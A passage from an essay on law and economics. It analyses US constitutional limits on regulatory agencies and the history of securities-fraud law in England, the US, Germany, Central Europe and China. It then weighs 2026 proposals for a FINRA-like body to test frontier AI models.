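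That test is easy to pass. The Court has not struck down a federal statute for excessive delegation since 1935, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Justices Roberts and Gorsuch Cast Doubt on the FTC's UDAP Rulemaking Authority* (2026). Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to license broadcasters according to "public convenience, interest, or necessity", so a statute that told an agency to keep frontier models safe and secure would probably survive. Justice Neil Gorsuch wants a stricter test, but three of the other conservative justices did not appear ready to join him after the Court upheld another delegation in 2025, according to commentary in HeraldNet.

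Stretching an old statute to cover AI would be riskier. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims extraordinary power must point to clear permission from Congress. An agency that tried to license AI models under a general consumer protection law would probably lose. The courts decide which questions are major enough for the doctrine to apply, and on those questions only Congress can extend the law. A legislature that wants an agency to be able to act on unforeseen dangers therefore has to grant that power explicitly and in advance.

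The First Amendment may restrict the agency even then. Mark and Scher argue that limiting the release of open models, or access to a model through a programming interface, would be a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before publication. Courts rarely allow prior restraints. But Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so it is uncertain how far this objection applies.

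### Who decides what the statute means

For forty years, the *Chevron* doctrine required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, as López-Bermúdez explains in *Between Contract and Command*. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, but they now decide for themselves what the statute means.

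In Pistor and Xu's terms, *Loper Bright* moved some residual lawmaking power from regulators to courts. If a statute covers "frontier models" and an agency applies it to a small model trained on a large one's answers, the developer could ignore the agency, and a court could decide two years later that the agency was wrong. Regulation now suffers more from the uncertainty that weakens lawsuits. If the sanction for breaking a rule is 400 and there is a 0.6 chance that a court will uphold the rule, the expected sanction is only 240, even when the agency catches every violation.

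Congress can avoid much of this by expressly authorising the agency to define terms and fill in details. Courts must respect such a grant and check only that the agency stayed within it and acted reasonably. *Loper Bright* therefore weakens the case for regulating AI under existing statutes more than the case for a new agency under a carefully drafted statute.

### Who can impose a fine

The Supreme Court has also moved the final decision on many penalties to juries. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own tribunal, because the Seventh Amendment entitles the defendant to a jury trial. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that more than 200 statutes let agencies impose civil penalties.

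The effect was narrower than some had feared. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) describes a case over orders that fined four phone companies about 196 million dollars in total for failing to protect customers' location data. In June 2026 the Court upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one, because the orders were not binding. A company could refuse to pay. The Justice Department then had five years from the order to sue, and it would have to prove the whole case again to a jury. In the meantime the company owed no interest, and the FCC could not hold the unpaid fine against it.

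An AI agency could lawfully work the same way, but its fines would be slower and less certain. It might also depend on the Justice Department, which has its own priorities and may decline to sue. Congress could remove that dependence by letting the agency bring its own cases. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, small and frequent fines are the regulator's main advantage over courts, so *Jarkesy* weakens the argument for an agency when the problem is routine violations.

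The ruling probably limits agencies' power to stop an activity less than their power to impose money penalties. Courts have historically issued injunctions without a jury, and the Seventh Amendment cases mainly concern money penalties. An agency with clear authority from Congress could still order a developer to add safeguards or hold back a model, subject to judicial review.

### Who can fire the regulator

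In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and another commissioner in March 2025 without alleging inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds the statute allowed. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect such officials from being removed at will.

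According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably remove members of dozens of agencies at will, because the Court's reasoning treats making binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive power. The Court preserved protection for Federal Reserve governors in a separate case on the same day, but an AI regulator has no history comparable to the Federal Reserve's to rely on.

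Protecting commissioners from dismissal had not prevented capture. In his concurrence, Gorsuch recounts that William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, had close connections with timber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. President Roosevelt fired him despite that protection. The Court held the dismissal unlawful, but Humphrey had died during the case, so the ruling only helped his heirs recover his back pay. An elected president can now dismiss a captured regulator, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* welcomes the president's ability to oversee these agencies' rules. But a president can also dismiss an honest regulator who refuses a favour to a political ally. A company that wants such a favour now has to win over one office instead of a majority of commissioners.

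Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about the powers Congress had given these agencies on the assumption that no president would direct them. He wrote of the power to create new regulatory crimes that "now the pen ultimately rests in the President's hand". A business out of favour could face the FCC, the FTC and the SEC at once. Congress would also struggle to take such powers back. It can delegate them by a simple majority, but a president who wants to keep them can veto a repeal, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber.

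The more freely an agency can extend its own reach, the more power Congress would be handing to whoever is president. This is a serious objection to the discretionary regulator that Pistor and Xu recommend for dangers nobody can yet describe. Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority of commissioners, which might force the president's appointees to win over a member from the other party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such requirements can stop an agency from acting quickly, or from acting at all. An AI agency with that problem would lose much of its purpose.

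### Could a private body be independent instead?

Thomas thinks a self-regulatory organisation could restore some independence. This is an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency's supervision, as FINRA does under the SEC. The president could fire the agency's leaders but not the members of the private board. However, under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot let a private body bind companies on its own authority, so Thomas accepts that the agency would have to approve every new rule.

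In *Move Fast and Delegate Things* (2026), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, examined whether such a body could survive constitutional scrutiny. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he takes seriously the arguments for delegation: government has less expertise than the developers and moves too slowly, and other countries might accept an independent evaluator more readily than an American agency. But he thinks advocates may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers or the recurring failures of self-regulation.

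Frazier (2026) explains in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that the government supervision needed to make a private regulator constitutional removes much of the benefit of having one. The more a private body can force on unwilling companies, the more supervision courts are likely to demand, and every extra approval or appeal takes time. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion can end a broker's business, and an order blocking a model could do similar damage to a developer.

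Frazier would therefore separate testing from coercion. Specialised private bodies would develop tests and audit developers, each under an agency that already knows the field, such as health or cybersecurity. The agency would issue any order to disclose evidence, pay a penalty or stop a deployment, or the order would take effect only after a prompt review. This division should be easier to defend in court. But it leaves these orders with officials the president can fire, so it gives up much of the independence Thomas hoped to gain.

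In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) objects even to FINRA, arguing that its staff enforce federal law without being appointed in the way the Constitution requires for federal officers. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that prefers free markets to regulation and has asked a court to accept this argument. Thomas values the private board because the president cannot remove its members, but Morgan would consider the board unlawful for nearly the same reason. The Supreme Court did not decide the point in *Slaughter*, but it insisted that those who execute the law must answer to the president, which gives Morgan's argument some support.

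In September 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in response that any federal AI regulator would answer to the White House (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). He proposes instead that an independent board without a regulator's powers write a safety standard, and that auditors check developers against it. Developers already publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test some models before release, but he says no independent party checks that they followed their own procedures.

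Gadinis uses international accounting standards as his example. In 1973, accountants' professional bodies set up a committee to write them. A 2001 reform separated the standard-setters from the industry that funded them, and the standard-setters became full-time and gave up their ties to firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

Government power mattered a lot in that story, though. By Gadinis's own account, the 2001 reform followed the SEC's refusal to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed, and companies use the standards because national laws require them to. Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect auditors, under the SEC's supervision, after independent auditors failed to stop the fraud at Enron. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rules that protected the board's members from removal, a decision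 the majority in *Slaughter* later relied on.

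## What happened in securities markets

The accounting board of 2002 followed more than a century of attempts to protect investors from false or missing information. Pistor and Xu based their theory on that history, mainly in England. They chose England partly because its courts worked well. In the United States, one could blame weak enforcement on corrupt judges, as Glaeser and Shleifer do in their model, but Pistor and Xu found much less concern about judicial failure in England. If honest judges with wide power to develop the law still could not keep up with company promoters, replacing the judges would not have solved the problem.

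In 1853 the British government and other public bodies had issued about 70 percent of the securities on the London Stock Exchange. By 1900 they had issued 13.5 percent, and most of the rest came from railways, banks and other companies, many of them foreign. Buyers of company shares depended on the prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself when it offers shares to the public. At first English law had no special rules for misleading prospectuses, so courts applied the general law of contract, tort and crime.

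### Buyer beware

Under the contract law principle of *caveat emptor*, or "buyer beware", a buyer who failed to examine the goods had no claim. An English farming manual of the 1520s illustrated the principle with a horse that somebody had already ridden. Investors can't inspect a company's prospects as they would a horse, so they have to rely on what others tell them.

*Ex parte Briggs* (1866) tested how far the old principle applied. Briggs had bought shares in a company that said in its prospectus it would make and store malt and hops. After receiving the shares, he read the company's articles of association and found that its directors could also lend money to hop growers. He told his broker to sell, but trading in the shares had stopped, so he asked a court to cancel the purchase. The court said that an applicant for shares could not plead ignorance of the articles, which anyone could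 consult at the companies registry.

A year later the House of Lords limited this rule in a case about the Central Railway of Venezuela. The prospectus gave the impression that the company already held the concession for its line, but the company still had to buy it from middlemen for a tenth of the capital it was raising. The Lords held that a company that had told a plain untruth could not blame the buyer for believing it. Courts closed this gap quickly and on their own, but they left it uncertain exactly how much checking a buyer had to do when a prospectus was merely unclear.

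Briggs had lost for a different reason. A buyer who learned the truth and then behaved like an owner had affirmed the contract and could no longer cancel it. Nobody knew what counted as behaving like the owner of a share. Limited liability, which Parliament had introduced in 1855, also raised the question of whether shareholders could take their money back ahead of the company's creditors. The courts took decades to work through these questions.

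| What the shareholder had done | Case | Could he still cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Told a broker to sell after learning the facts | *Ex parte Briggs* (1866) | No |
| Tried to cancel after the company's creditors had started bankruptcy proceedings | *Oakes v Turquand* (1867) | No |
| Supported building a shorter railway than the prospectus had promised | *Sharpley v Louth and East Coast Railway* (1876) | No |
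| Sued when the company was insolvent but not yet in liquidation | *Tennent v City of Glasgow Bank* (1879) | No |
| Asked for his money back, met a refusal and let the matter rest for a year | *Re Scottish Petroleum* (1883) | No |
| Discovered the fraud only when the company demanded payment for his shares | *Aaron's Reefs v Twiss* (1896) | Yes |
| Stated in an affidavit, before liquidation began, that he would counterclaim | *Whiteley's Case* (1900) | Yes |

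Each of these rulings looks reasonable and made the law clearer for later shareholders in the same position, but the next shareholder's position was usually slightly different.

Contract law also gave buyers a claim only against the person who had sold them the shares, and no ruling on affirmation could change that. In a busy market, the seller was usually another investor who knew nothing about the fraud. Many companies also did not last long. Of the 6,111 limited companies registered between 1866 and 1874, about 31 percent proved abortive, as did 45 percent of those registered from 1878 to 1880. Many of these were presumably honest failures, but the right to cancel a contract with an empty company was worth little whatever the cause of its failure.

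### Honest directors and false prospectuses

Many investors therefore sued the directors and promoters in tort, for deceit. Tort law did not require a contract, but judges had developed it mostly for injuries to people and property. They now had to decide which statements could count as a wrong.

One difficulty was how to treat companies that left important facts out of a prospectus. The bank Overend, Gurney had sold shares to the public without disclosing a contract that made it responsible for the huge liabilities of the business it succeeded. After the bank failed, a court accepted in 1867 that leaving out an important fact could amount to misrepresentation. But it found no liability, because company law did not require a prospectus to disclose contracts. Parliament amended the Companies Act the same year to require a prospectus to give the date of every contract and the names of the parties.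 This was nearly useless, because investors received long lists that did not reveal what the contracts said and mixed the dangerous ones with the routine ones. In 1900 Parliament exempted routine and older contracts and required companies to name a place where people could read the others. By 1929 the act had a detailed schedule of what a prospectus must contain.

Courts also had difficulty with false statements that directors believed. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), a tramway company's prospectus claimed the right to use steam power instead of horses. The company still needed official consent, which it later received for only part of the line. The company failed and a shareholder sued the directors. The House of Lords agreed that the statement was false, but held that deceit required fraud, and that these "five men of good character and conduct" had honestly believed what they wrote. One of the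 Lords suggested that Parliament might wish to make companies guarantee the truth of a prospectus. The judges also worried that liability for honest mistakes would drive respectable people out of company promotion and leave it to less respectable ones.

Within a year, Parliament passed the Directors' Liability Act 1890, which made a director pay for a false statement unless he could prove that he had reasonable grounds to believe it. Pistor and Xu describe this as a move from Type II to Type I incomplete law. The Lords had specified one kind of wrong, fraud, which let careless directors escape. The act specified a broad outcome, investors losing money through untrue statements, and left courts to decide which grounds for belief were reasonable. It applied only to securities. The House of Lords did not accept until 1963 that investors and lenders could sometimes sue over careless statements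 in other business.

Investors who bought on the stock exchange waited even longer for a remedy. In *Peek v Gurney* (1873), the House of Lords held that a prospectus was addressed only to the people who bought the original shares, so later buyers could not rely on it. A father and son with a gold mine in the Transvaal then exploited this gap. They issued a prospectus with false figures, and a few weeks later the son arranged a newspaper story about a rich discovery. A man who had kept the prospectus bought shares on the market and lost his money. In 1896 the court let him recover because the prospectus and the story formed a single scheme, but it did not change the general rule. An English judge did not accept until 1996 that a modern prospectus might be meant for later buyers too.

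Criminal law changed more slowly than tort law. The Larceny Act 1861 made it an offence for a director to publish a statement that he knew to be false in an important respect, with intent to induce people to part with their property. It did not mention omissions. Lord Kylsant, the chairman of a shipping company, put his name to a prospectus that contained only accurate figures but did not reveal the company's recent large trading losses. In 1931, seventy years after the act was passed, the Court of Criminal Appeal upheld his conviction, reasoning that a document can be false as a whole even if each sentence in it is true. Parliament passed a new fraud statute in 1939 against the share-pushing schemes of that decade, but it took effect only in 1944. Its 1958 replacement explicitly covered reckless statements and dishonest concealment.

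### Did the gaps weaken deterrence?

These cases are good evidence that the law was incomplete and stayed incomplete despite attempts to fix it, but weaker evidence that incompleteness caused the frauds. Pistor and Xu selected the cases, though they say they did not do so to make courts or Parliament look bad, and nobody has complete criminal statistics for the period. Prosecutions were also rare because fraud was hard to prove and because England had no public prosecutor until the 1870s, so victims had to bring criminal cases themselves. In the notation used earlier, both *p* (the chance that someone brings a case with evidence) and *q* (the chance that the law covers the act) were low.

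Pistor and Xu also argue that judges and Parliament undermined deterrence when they broadened liability, because directors became less certain of the rules. That does not follow, because even a vague law deters an act better than a precise law that doesn't cover it, provided the vague law does. After *Derry v Peek*, an honest but careless director faced a *q* of about zero. The 1890 act was vaguer than the ruling, but it raised *q*, and a director unsure what counted as reasonable grounds had a reason to check the facts. Calfee and Craswell's model suggests that he might even check too much.

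London also had the world's largest securities market before 1914, while most of these gaps were still open. Investors kept buying securities, though they may have lost a great deal of money because of the gaps.

### The exchange as a regulator

A stock exchange could refuse a company before anyone bought its shares, which no court would do. The earliest example Pistor and Xu found is from 1827, when London's exchange for foreign securities turned away a government that had defaulted on earlier debts. That remained an isolated case for some time, and the London exchange mostly admitted securities according to how much business they would bring its members.

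Late in the nineteenth century the exchange began requiring a copy of the prospectus and a formal declaration of how many shares the public had received and how much they had paid. Historians disagree about whether these requirements amounted to regulation before the First World War. By 1929 the Companies Act required more than the exchange did. After share-pushing in the 1930s damaged investors' confidence and the government threatened to intervene, the exchange tightened its disclosure rules and checked companies' submissions more carefully. Parliament was satisfied enough that the Companies Act of 1948 exempted companies that met the exchange's standards from some of its disclosure rules.

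The exchange then acted much as a regulator should under the theory. It required audited accounts, disclosure of directors' pay from 1954, and half-yearly reports from 1965, while the statute hardly changed. Its Quotations Department could refuse a listing and applied a deliberately open standard that required companies to supply whatever investors needed to make an informed judgement. British companies normally issued and listed their shares in one step, so these rules applied to almost every public company.

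The Department of Trade had similar powers in the same period and barely used them. The 1948 act let it investigate companies, demand their books and sue on behalf of shareholders. It could also adjust the disclosure rules, provided it did not make them "more onerous". But the department did not routinely read companies' reports, and it acted mainly after suspected fraud had already harmed someone. So the powers that define a regulator in Pistor and Xu's theory are not enough to make an agency act proactively.

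The Financial Services Act 1986 made the exchange the official authority for listings, under state supervision. In 2000 Parliament transferred that role to a state agency, the Financial Services Authority. Pistor and Xu do not try to explain why self-regulation gave way to state regulation. They concede that the exchange might have delayed its own rules much longer without the threat of legislation, so London is a doubtful example of an industry choosing to regulate itself.

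### The United States and Germany

The New York Stock Exchange required companies to report their outstanding shares and capital from 1853, recommended annual reports in 1895 and set up a fraud bureau in 1923. But American companies could sell shares without listing them there. States tried to cover those sales, and by 1933, 39 of them had "blue sky" laws against securities fraud, 37 of which had strengthened their antifraud provisions. A seller could still operate from another state. American courts kept to the English rule in *Derry v Peek*, which England had abandoned for prospectuses. In 1931 New York's highest court cited the case when it refused to hold careless accountants liable to a lender who had relied on their work.

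After the crash of 1929, Congress went straight to advance registration and disclosure in the Securities Act of 1933, whereas the English had extended liability step by step. The Federal Trade Commission administered the act until the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC. The SEC can delay or stop an offering whose papers are deficient, summon witnesses, demand records and ask a court for an injunction. Registration does not mean that it considers a security a good investment. Pistor and Xu write that the New York exchange supported these laws, but its president, Richard Whitney, led a campaign against the 1934 act.

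James Landis, who helped draft the 1933 act and became the SEC's second chairman, gave two more reasons in his 1938 book why courts were not enough. An agency treats similar companies alike from the start, while courts become consistent only through slow appeals. An agency can also investigate for itself, which helps it decide whom to pursue and what its next rule should be. This link between investigating and rulemaking is central to Pistor and Xu's case for the SEC, because without it, an expert committee of Congress could have written the rules instead.

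Landis saw "dangers implicit in this combination of functions". He thought an agency's narrow field, its professional staff, the need to support every order with facts, and review by the courts would keep it in check. He was defending an institution he had helped build, so his book is better evidence of what the founders intended than of how well the agency worked.

Germany faced the same frauds. In the *Lucca-Pistoja* case of 1861, investors bought bonds in an Italian railway through a Frankfurt bank, whose prospectus left out crucial facts. As an intermediary, the bank was liable only for intentional wrongdoing. Germany let companies register freely from 1870, and by 1873 the market had boomed and crashed. Lawmakers responded with stricter company law in 1884 and a Stock Exchange Law in 1896 that put the exchanges under state control. Each exchange had an office to screen new listings,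 but the upper house of parliament wrote the admission rules and was slow to change them. Companies could avoid the rules by selling shares off the exchange. Germany had no federal securities regulator until 1994, and the new regulator could not sue wrongdoers or order them to stop.

Pistor and Xu think this division of powers held back the German stock market. It may have, but two world wars, hyperinflation and a banking system that financed industry directly are also likely causes. The timing of regulation is a harder problem for their theory. All three countries had incomplete law and serious frauds by the 1870s, but they did not acquire national state regulators until 1934, 1986 and 1994. Pistor and Xu answer that politics may determine when a regulator appears, while incomplete law explains why the demand for one arises. That may be right, but a theory that allows a delay of a century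 is hard to refute with historical evidence.

### Poland and the Czech Republic

Economists have tried to test whether regulators or courts are better enforcers by comparing countries. In *Coase versus the Coasians* (2001), Edward Glaeser, Simon Johnson and Andrei Shleifer compared Poland with the neighbouring Czech Republic. Both countries built stock markets from nothing after communism. Poland set up an independent securities commission early, gave it strict disclosure rules to enforce and required brokers to be licensed. The Czech government took a hands-off approach and had no independent commission until 1998.

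Warsaw's exchange opened in 1991 with five companies and had about 200 by the end of the decade. Prague's exchange listed more than 1,500 companies in the mid-1990s because the government had privatised them by handing out vouchers. A few years later it listed fewer than 300. Insiders had stripped assets from many Czech companies at the expense of small shareholders. The drop in listings exaggerates the market's collapse, since the exchange removed many shares that nobody traded, but new companies went to Warsaw to raise capital and largely stayed away from Prague.

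Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer attributed the difference to incentives. A judge who is supposed to be neutral gains nothing from the effort of working out whether a complicated transaction cheated shareholders. A government can reward a regulator for finding violations, but risks making the regulator overzealous. Pistor and Xu object that regulators would be needed even if judges had perfect incentives. Poland's success fits both explanations equally well, and it also fits a third, that selling companies gradually to willing investors produces a healthier market than distributing over a thousand at once.

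### Why two large studies disagree

A comparison of many countries can reduce the influence of such local differences. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006), in *What Works in Securities Laws?*, examined the rules for selling new shares in 49 countries. They scored each country's law on what a prospectus had to disclose, how easily investors could recover losses from those responsible for it, and what powers the public regulator had. They then checked which scores went with stronger stock markets, controlling for national income, the efficiency of the courts and the quality of company law. Their measures of market strength, according to the NBER's summary of the paper, included the value of listed shares relative to the economy, the number of listed companies relative to population and the value of new share offerings.

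Disclosure and liability rules were associated with stronger markets, but the regulator's powers hardly were. If this is right, Pistor and Xu's account is much weaker, because the private lawsuits that supposedly failed in England work well across the world, provided the law is clear about what a company must disclose.

Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, repeated the analysis but measured public enforcement by the regulator's resources rather than its legal powers. They used its budget relative to the size of the economy and its staff relative to population. They confirmed the result for disclosure but reversed the other two results. Countries with better-resourced regulators had stronger markets, while liability rules mattered much less.

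Measuring public enforcement by legal powers or by staffing can lead to opposite conclusions. In a hypothetical case, two countries of ten million people have identical securities statutes, so their regulators receive the same score for legal powers, but one regulator employs 300 people and the other 15. If the first country has the stronger market, a study of statutes would find that public enforcement makes no difference, because the scores are equal, while a study of staffing would find a large effect. Britain's Department of Trade after 1948 would have scored quite well on powers but badly on any measure of how it used them.

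Resources are therefore probably the better measure of what a regulator does. But a large stock market generates fees, complaints and work that can enlarge the regulator, so a strong market may lead to a big budget rather than the reverse. The comparison with private enforcement was also somewhat unequal, because Jackson and Roe measured public enforcement by money and staff but private enforcement by the rules on paper. A country can have generous liability rules but few lawsuits, for example because it has no class actions, just as it can have a regulator with broad powers and no staff. Private enforcement might have performed better if it had been measured by the number of lawsuits.

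In an earlier draft of their paper, which also covered 49 countries, La Porta and colleagues (2002) found that public enforcement did benefit securities markets, especially in countries with efficient bureaucracies. Because the result changed between draft and publication, it is a weak basis for policy, whichever version is correct.

Later research has mostly favoured public enforcement, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024). In an earlier study, from 2002, Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk found that 87 of 103 countries with stock markets had laws against insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone under them. The laws alone had no measurable effect on what companies paid to raise capital, but enforcement was associated with a significant fall in that cost.

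All sides agree about disclosure, which supports Pistor and Xu's argument more than it first appears to. La Porta and colleagues count disclosure rules as support for private enforcement, because an investor can more easily sue over a missing item if the law required it. But someone has to list the required items before any harm occurs and keep the list up to date, as the English Parliament did slowly and the London exchange did faster. The data support making rules in advance, but they don't settle how far a regulator, rather than investors and their lawyers, should enforce them.

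### When the agency's own law has gaps

The SEC has had broad rulemaking powers for ninety years and still encounters conduct that the law may not cover. Insider trading usually means that an insider trades their own company's shares on confidential information. In shadow trading, the insider uses such information to trade another company's shares. When Disney announced a cheap rival to Netflix's streaming service, Netflix's shares fell by 5 percent. A Disney executive who knew in advance could have profited by betting against Netflix without trading Disney's shares. Enriques, Lee and Romano argue in *The Placebo Effect of Insider Dealing Regulation* (2025) that shadow trading harms investors and markets in the same ways as ordinary insider trading.

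Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned in 2016 that Pfizer was about to buy his employer. He promptly invested in Incyte, another mid-sized drug company, and made more than $100,000 when its share price rose. The SEC sued in 2021, and a jury found him liable in 2024. The trial judge upheld the verdict and a penalty of $321,197.40, three times the profit, according to Freshfields' *Judge Upholds Jury Verdict in SEC's First Shadow Trading Case*.

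American law forbids trading on confidential information only when the trade breaches a duty, in this kind of case a duty to the employer who supplied the information. Medivation's policy barred employees from using its information to trade the securities of "another publicly traded company", including significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers or competitors. Panuwat argues that the list is complete and that Incyte was none of these, while the SEC treats the list as examples. Ten years after the trade, its legality may depend on the word "including". Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that at the appeal hearing in June 2026, one judge called the SEC's reading a "stretch", while another thought that the policy's drafters "knew what they were doing". The appeal court had not ruled when the law firm wrote. According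 to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*, no federal appeals court had yet recognised the theory behind the SEC's case.

The SEC has shown that it can act faster by writing a rule. In 1980 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Vincent Chiarella, a printer who had worked out the names of takeover targets from documents he was typesetting and bought their shares. The Court held that he had not broken the law because he owed the sellers no duty. Within months the SEC issued Rule 14e-3, which bans trading in a target's securities on confidential information about a tender offer, a public bid for its shares, whether or not the trader owes anyone a duty. This is the continuous lawmaking that Pistor and Xu expect from a regulator. But the SEC wrote the rule for the problem it had just met, so it does not cover shares in a company like Incyte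 that nobody is bidding for.

In the meantime, American employers decide much of what the law prohibits. One survey of 267 companies' codes found that about 53 percent barred employees from using inside information to trade shares of the company or its stakeholders, such as customers and suppliers, while the rest expressly mentioned only the company's own shares. In a later sample of 51 large companies, 37 barred trading any company's shares on such information. After the Panuwat case, Microsoft extended its policy to "economically linked" companies, but many others waited to see whether the SEC would bring more cases, according to Venable's *Trading in the Shadows* (2025). Private companies can thus hold residual lawmaking power through their personnel policies, a possibility missing from the theory's comparison of legislatures, courts and regulators.

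Europe has the opposite problem. EU law, which Britain kept after Brexit, covers information that relates "directly or indirectly" to a company and would affect its share price, so it plainly prohibits shadow trading. Enriques and colleagues asked specialists about enforcement in Britain and 24 EU countries. Of the 24 who replied, 23 knew of no case, and the other gave no details that would identify a case. A search of British enforcement actions up to August 2024 also found no cases. There is no direct evidence of how common the practice is in Europe, but studies have detected it in the United States, and European insiders have similar opportunities.

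A trader who risks a penalty of three times the profit and nothing else is deterred only if *p* times *q* is at least one third. In the United States *q* is in doubt. In Europe *q* is close to 1, but *p* appears to be close to zero, so a nearly complete law with a proactive enforcer deters very little. Enriques and colleagues suggest this is because regulators can keep the public's confidence by pursuing only the familiar offence, while insiders go on trading in other companies' shares. Almost none of the 200 retail investors they surveyed thought of such shadow trading as a way to profit from inside information. This fits Stigler's view of whom regulation serves, although limited budgets and the difficulty of spotting such trades could produce the same result.

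Courts still decide how much an agency may take from the violators it catches. Two federal appeals courts had let the SEC recover a wrongdoer's profits without showing that investors had lost money, and a third had required proof of loss. The Supreme Court resolved the conflict unanimously in the SEC's favor in June 2026 in *Sripetch v. SEC*, but left open several other questions about the remedy, according to Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers in Sripetch v. SEC* (2026).

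### The state as investors' protector in China

Pistor and Xu had found that China's early stock market relied on regional quotas more than on conventional regulation. Huang and He (2017), in *Investor protection in China's securities markets*, tested the theory on the much larger market that followed. They think the theory partly explains why Chinese courts have done so little for investors, since it predicts that regulators will take the leading role. But they find that central and local governments often protect investors directly by political means, and that this frequently matters more than what the courts or the securities regulator do.

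The state intervened directly in the crash of 2015, when state-backed institutions bought shares on a huge scale to hold up prices. Such purchases protect investors from losses, but they don't establish whether anyone broke a rule, clarify the law or deter future fraud. They may also encourage people to buy risky shares in the expectation of another rescue. Pistor and Xu's theory compares ways of making and enforcing law, so it explains little about a government that can use its own money and political authority to compensate for weak enforcement.

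## Does the comparison with securities regulation hold for frontier AI?

Several American plans from 2026 for regulating frontier AI copy the organisation of FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, but would use it for a different purpose.

### How FINRA works

Stock exchanges disciplined their own members long before the SEC existed, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let them continue under SEC oversight. FINRA dates from 2007, when the brokers' national association merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms, as Gruver (2026) recounts in *FDR’s lesson for AI regulation*.

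A brokerage has to join FINRA to trade securities, so it can't choose its regulator the way a company that sells shares can choose between exchanges with different rules. Congress didn't generally require brokerages to join such a body until 1983, according to the Washington Examiner. Industry fees pay for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026).

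FINRA drafts its own rules on subjects from record-keeping to money laundering. Minor changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Major revisions need the SEC's approval after public comment, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to the rules or delete parts of them. FINRA's staff inspect members and investigate suspected violations, and its penalties range from fines to a permanent ban. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

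In Pistor and Xu's terms, FINRA holds some residual lawmaking power and can enforce proactively, much as the London exchange did after 1948. But it regulates the people who sell securities, not the securities. A broker may sell shares in a company that is likely to fail, if the broker is honest with the customer and recommends only suitable investments. The proposed AI bodies would examine the product itself, and most of the plans would eventually let someone keep it off the market.

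### The proposals of 2026

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026. He argued that competition was stopping developers from investing enough in safety. Anthropic had just dropped a commitment on new model releases, explaining that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

An invented example shows why he wanted compulsory membership. Suppose an extra month of testing saves a developer 30 million dollars in expected accident losses. The delay costs it 10 million if its rivals delay too, but 100 million if they don't, because customers leave. Each developer therefore gains 20 million if they all test, but a developer that tests alone loses 70 million. If one developer could win 60 million in business by skipping the tests while the others ran them, a voluntary agreement would probably collapse. A rule that binds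 everyone removes that temptation. Such a rule also needs protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust law as the main legal limit on self-regulation.

In June the government gave developers another reason to want a regulator. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, so the company disabled them for a time, and OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought these interventions were excessive. The same month Google published a framework that adopted FINRA's structure under the name "FARO", according to Thomas's July article. Google wanted each country eventually to test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals.

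Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. Under the plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The testing body would define frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks and might update its tests every quarter. It could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry, which is the focus of Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

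Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan would give AI companies and Wall Street firms, which worried about cyberattacks, a larger part in setting safety standards. It was unclear which tests the body would use, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do, according to the story, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

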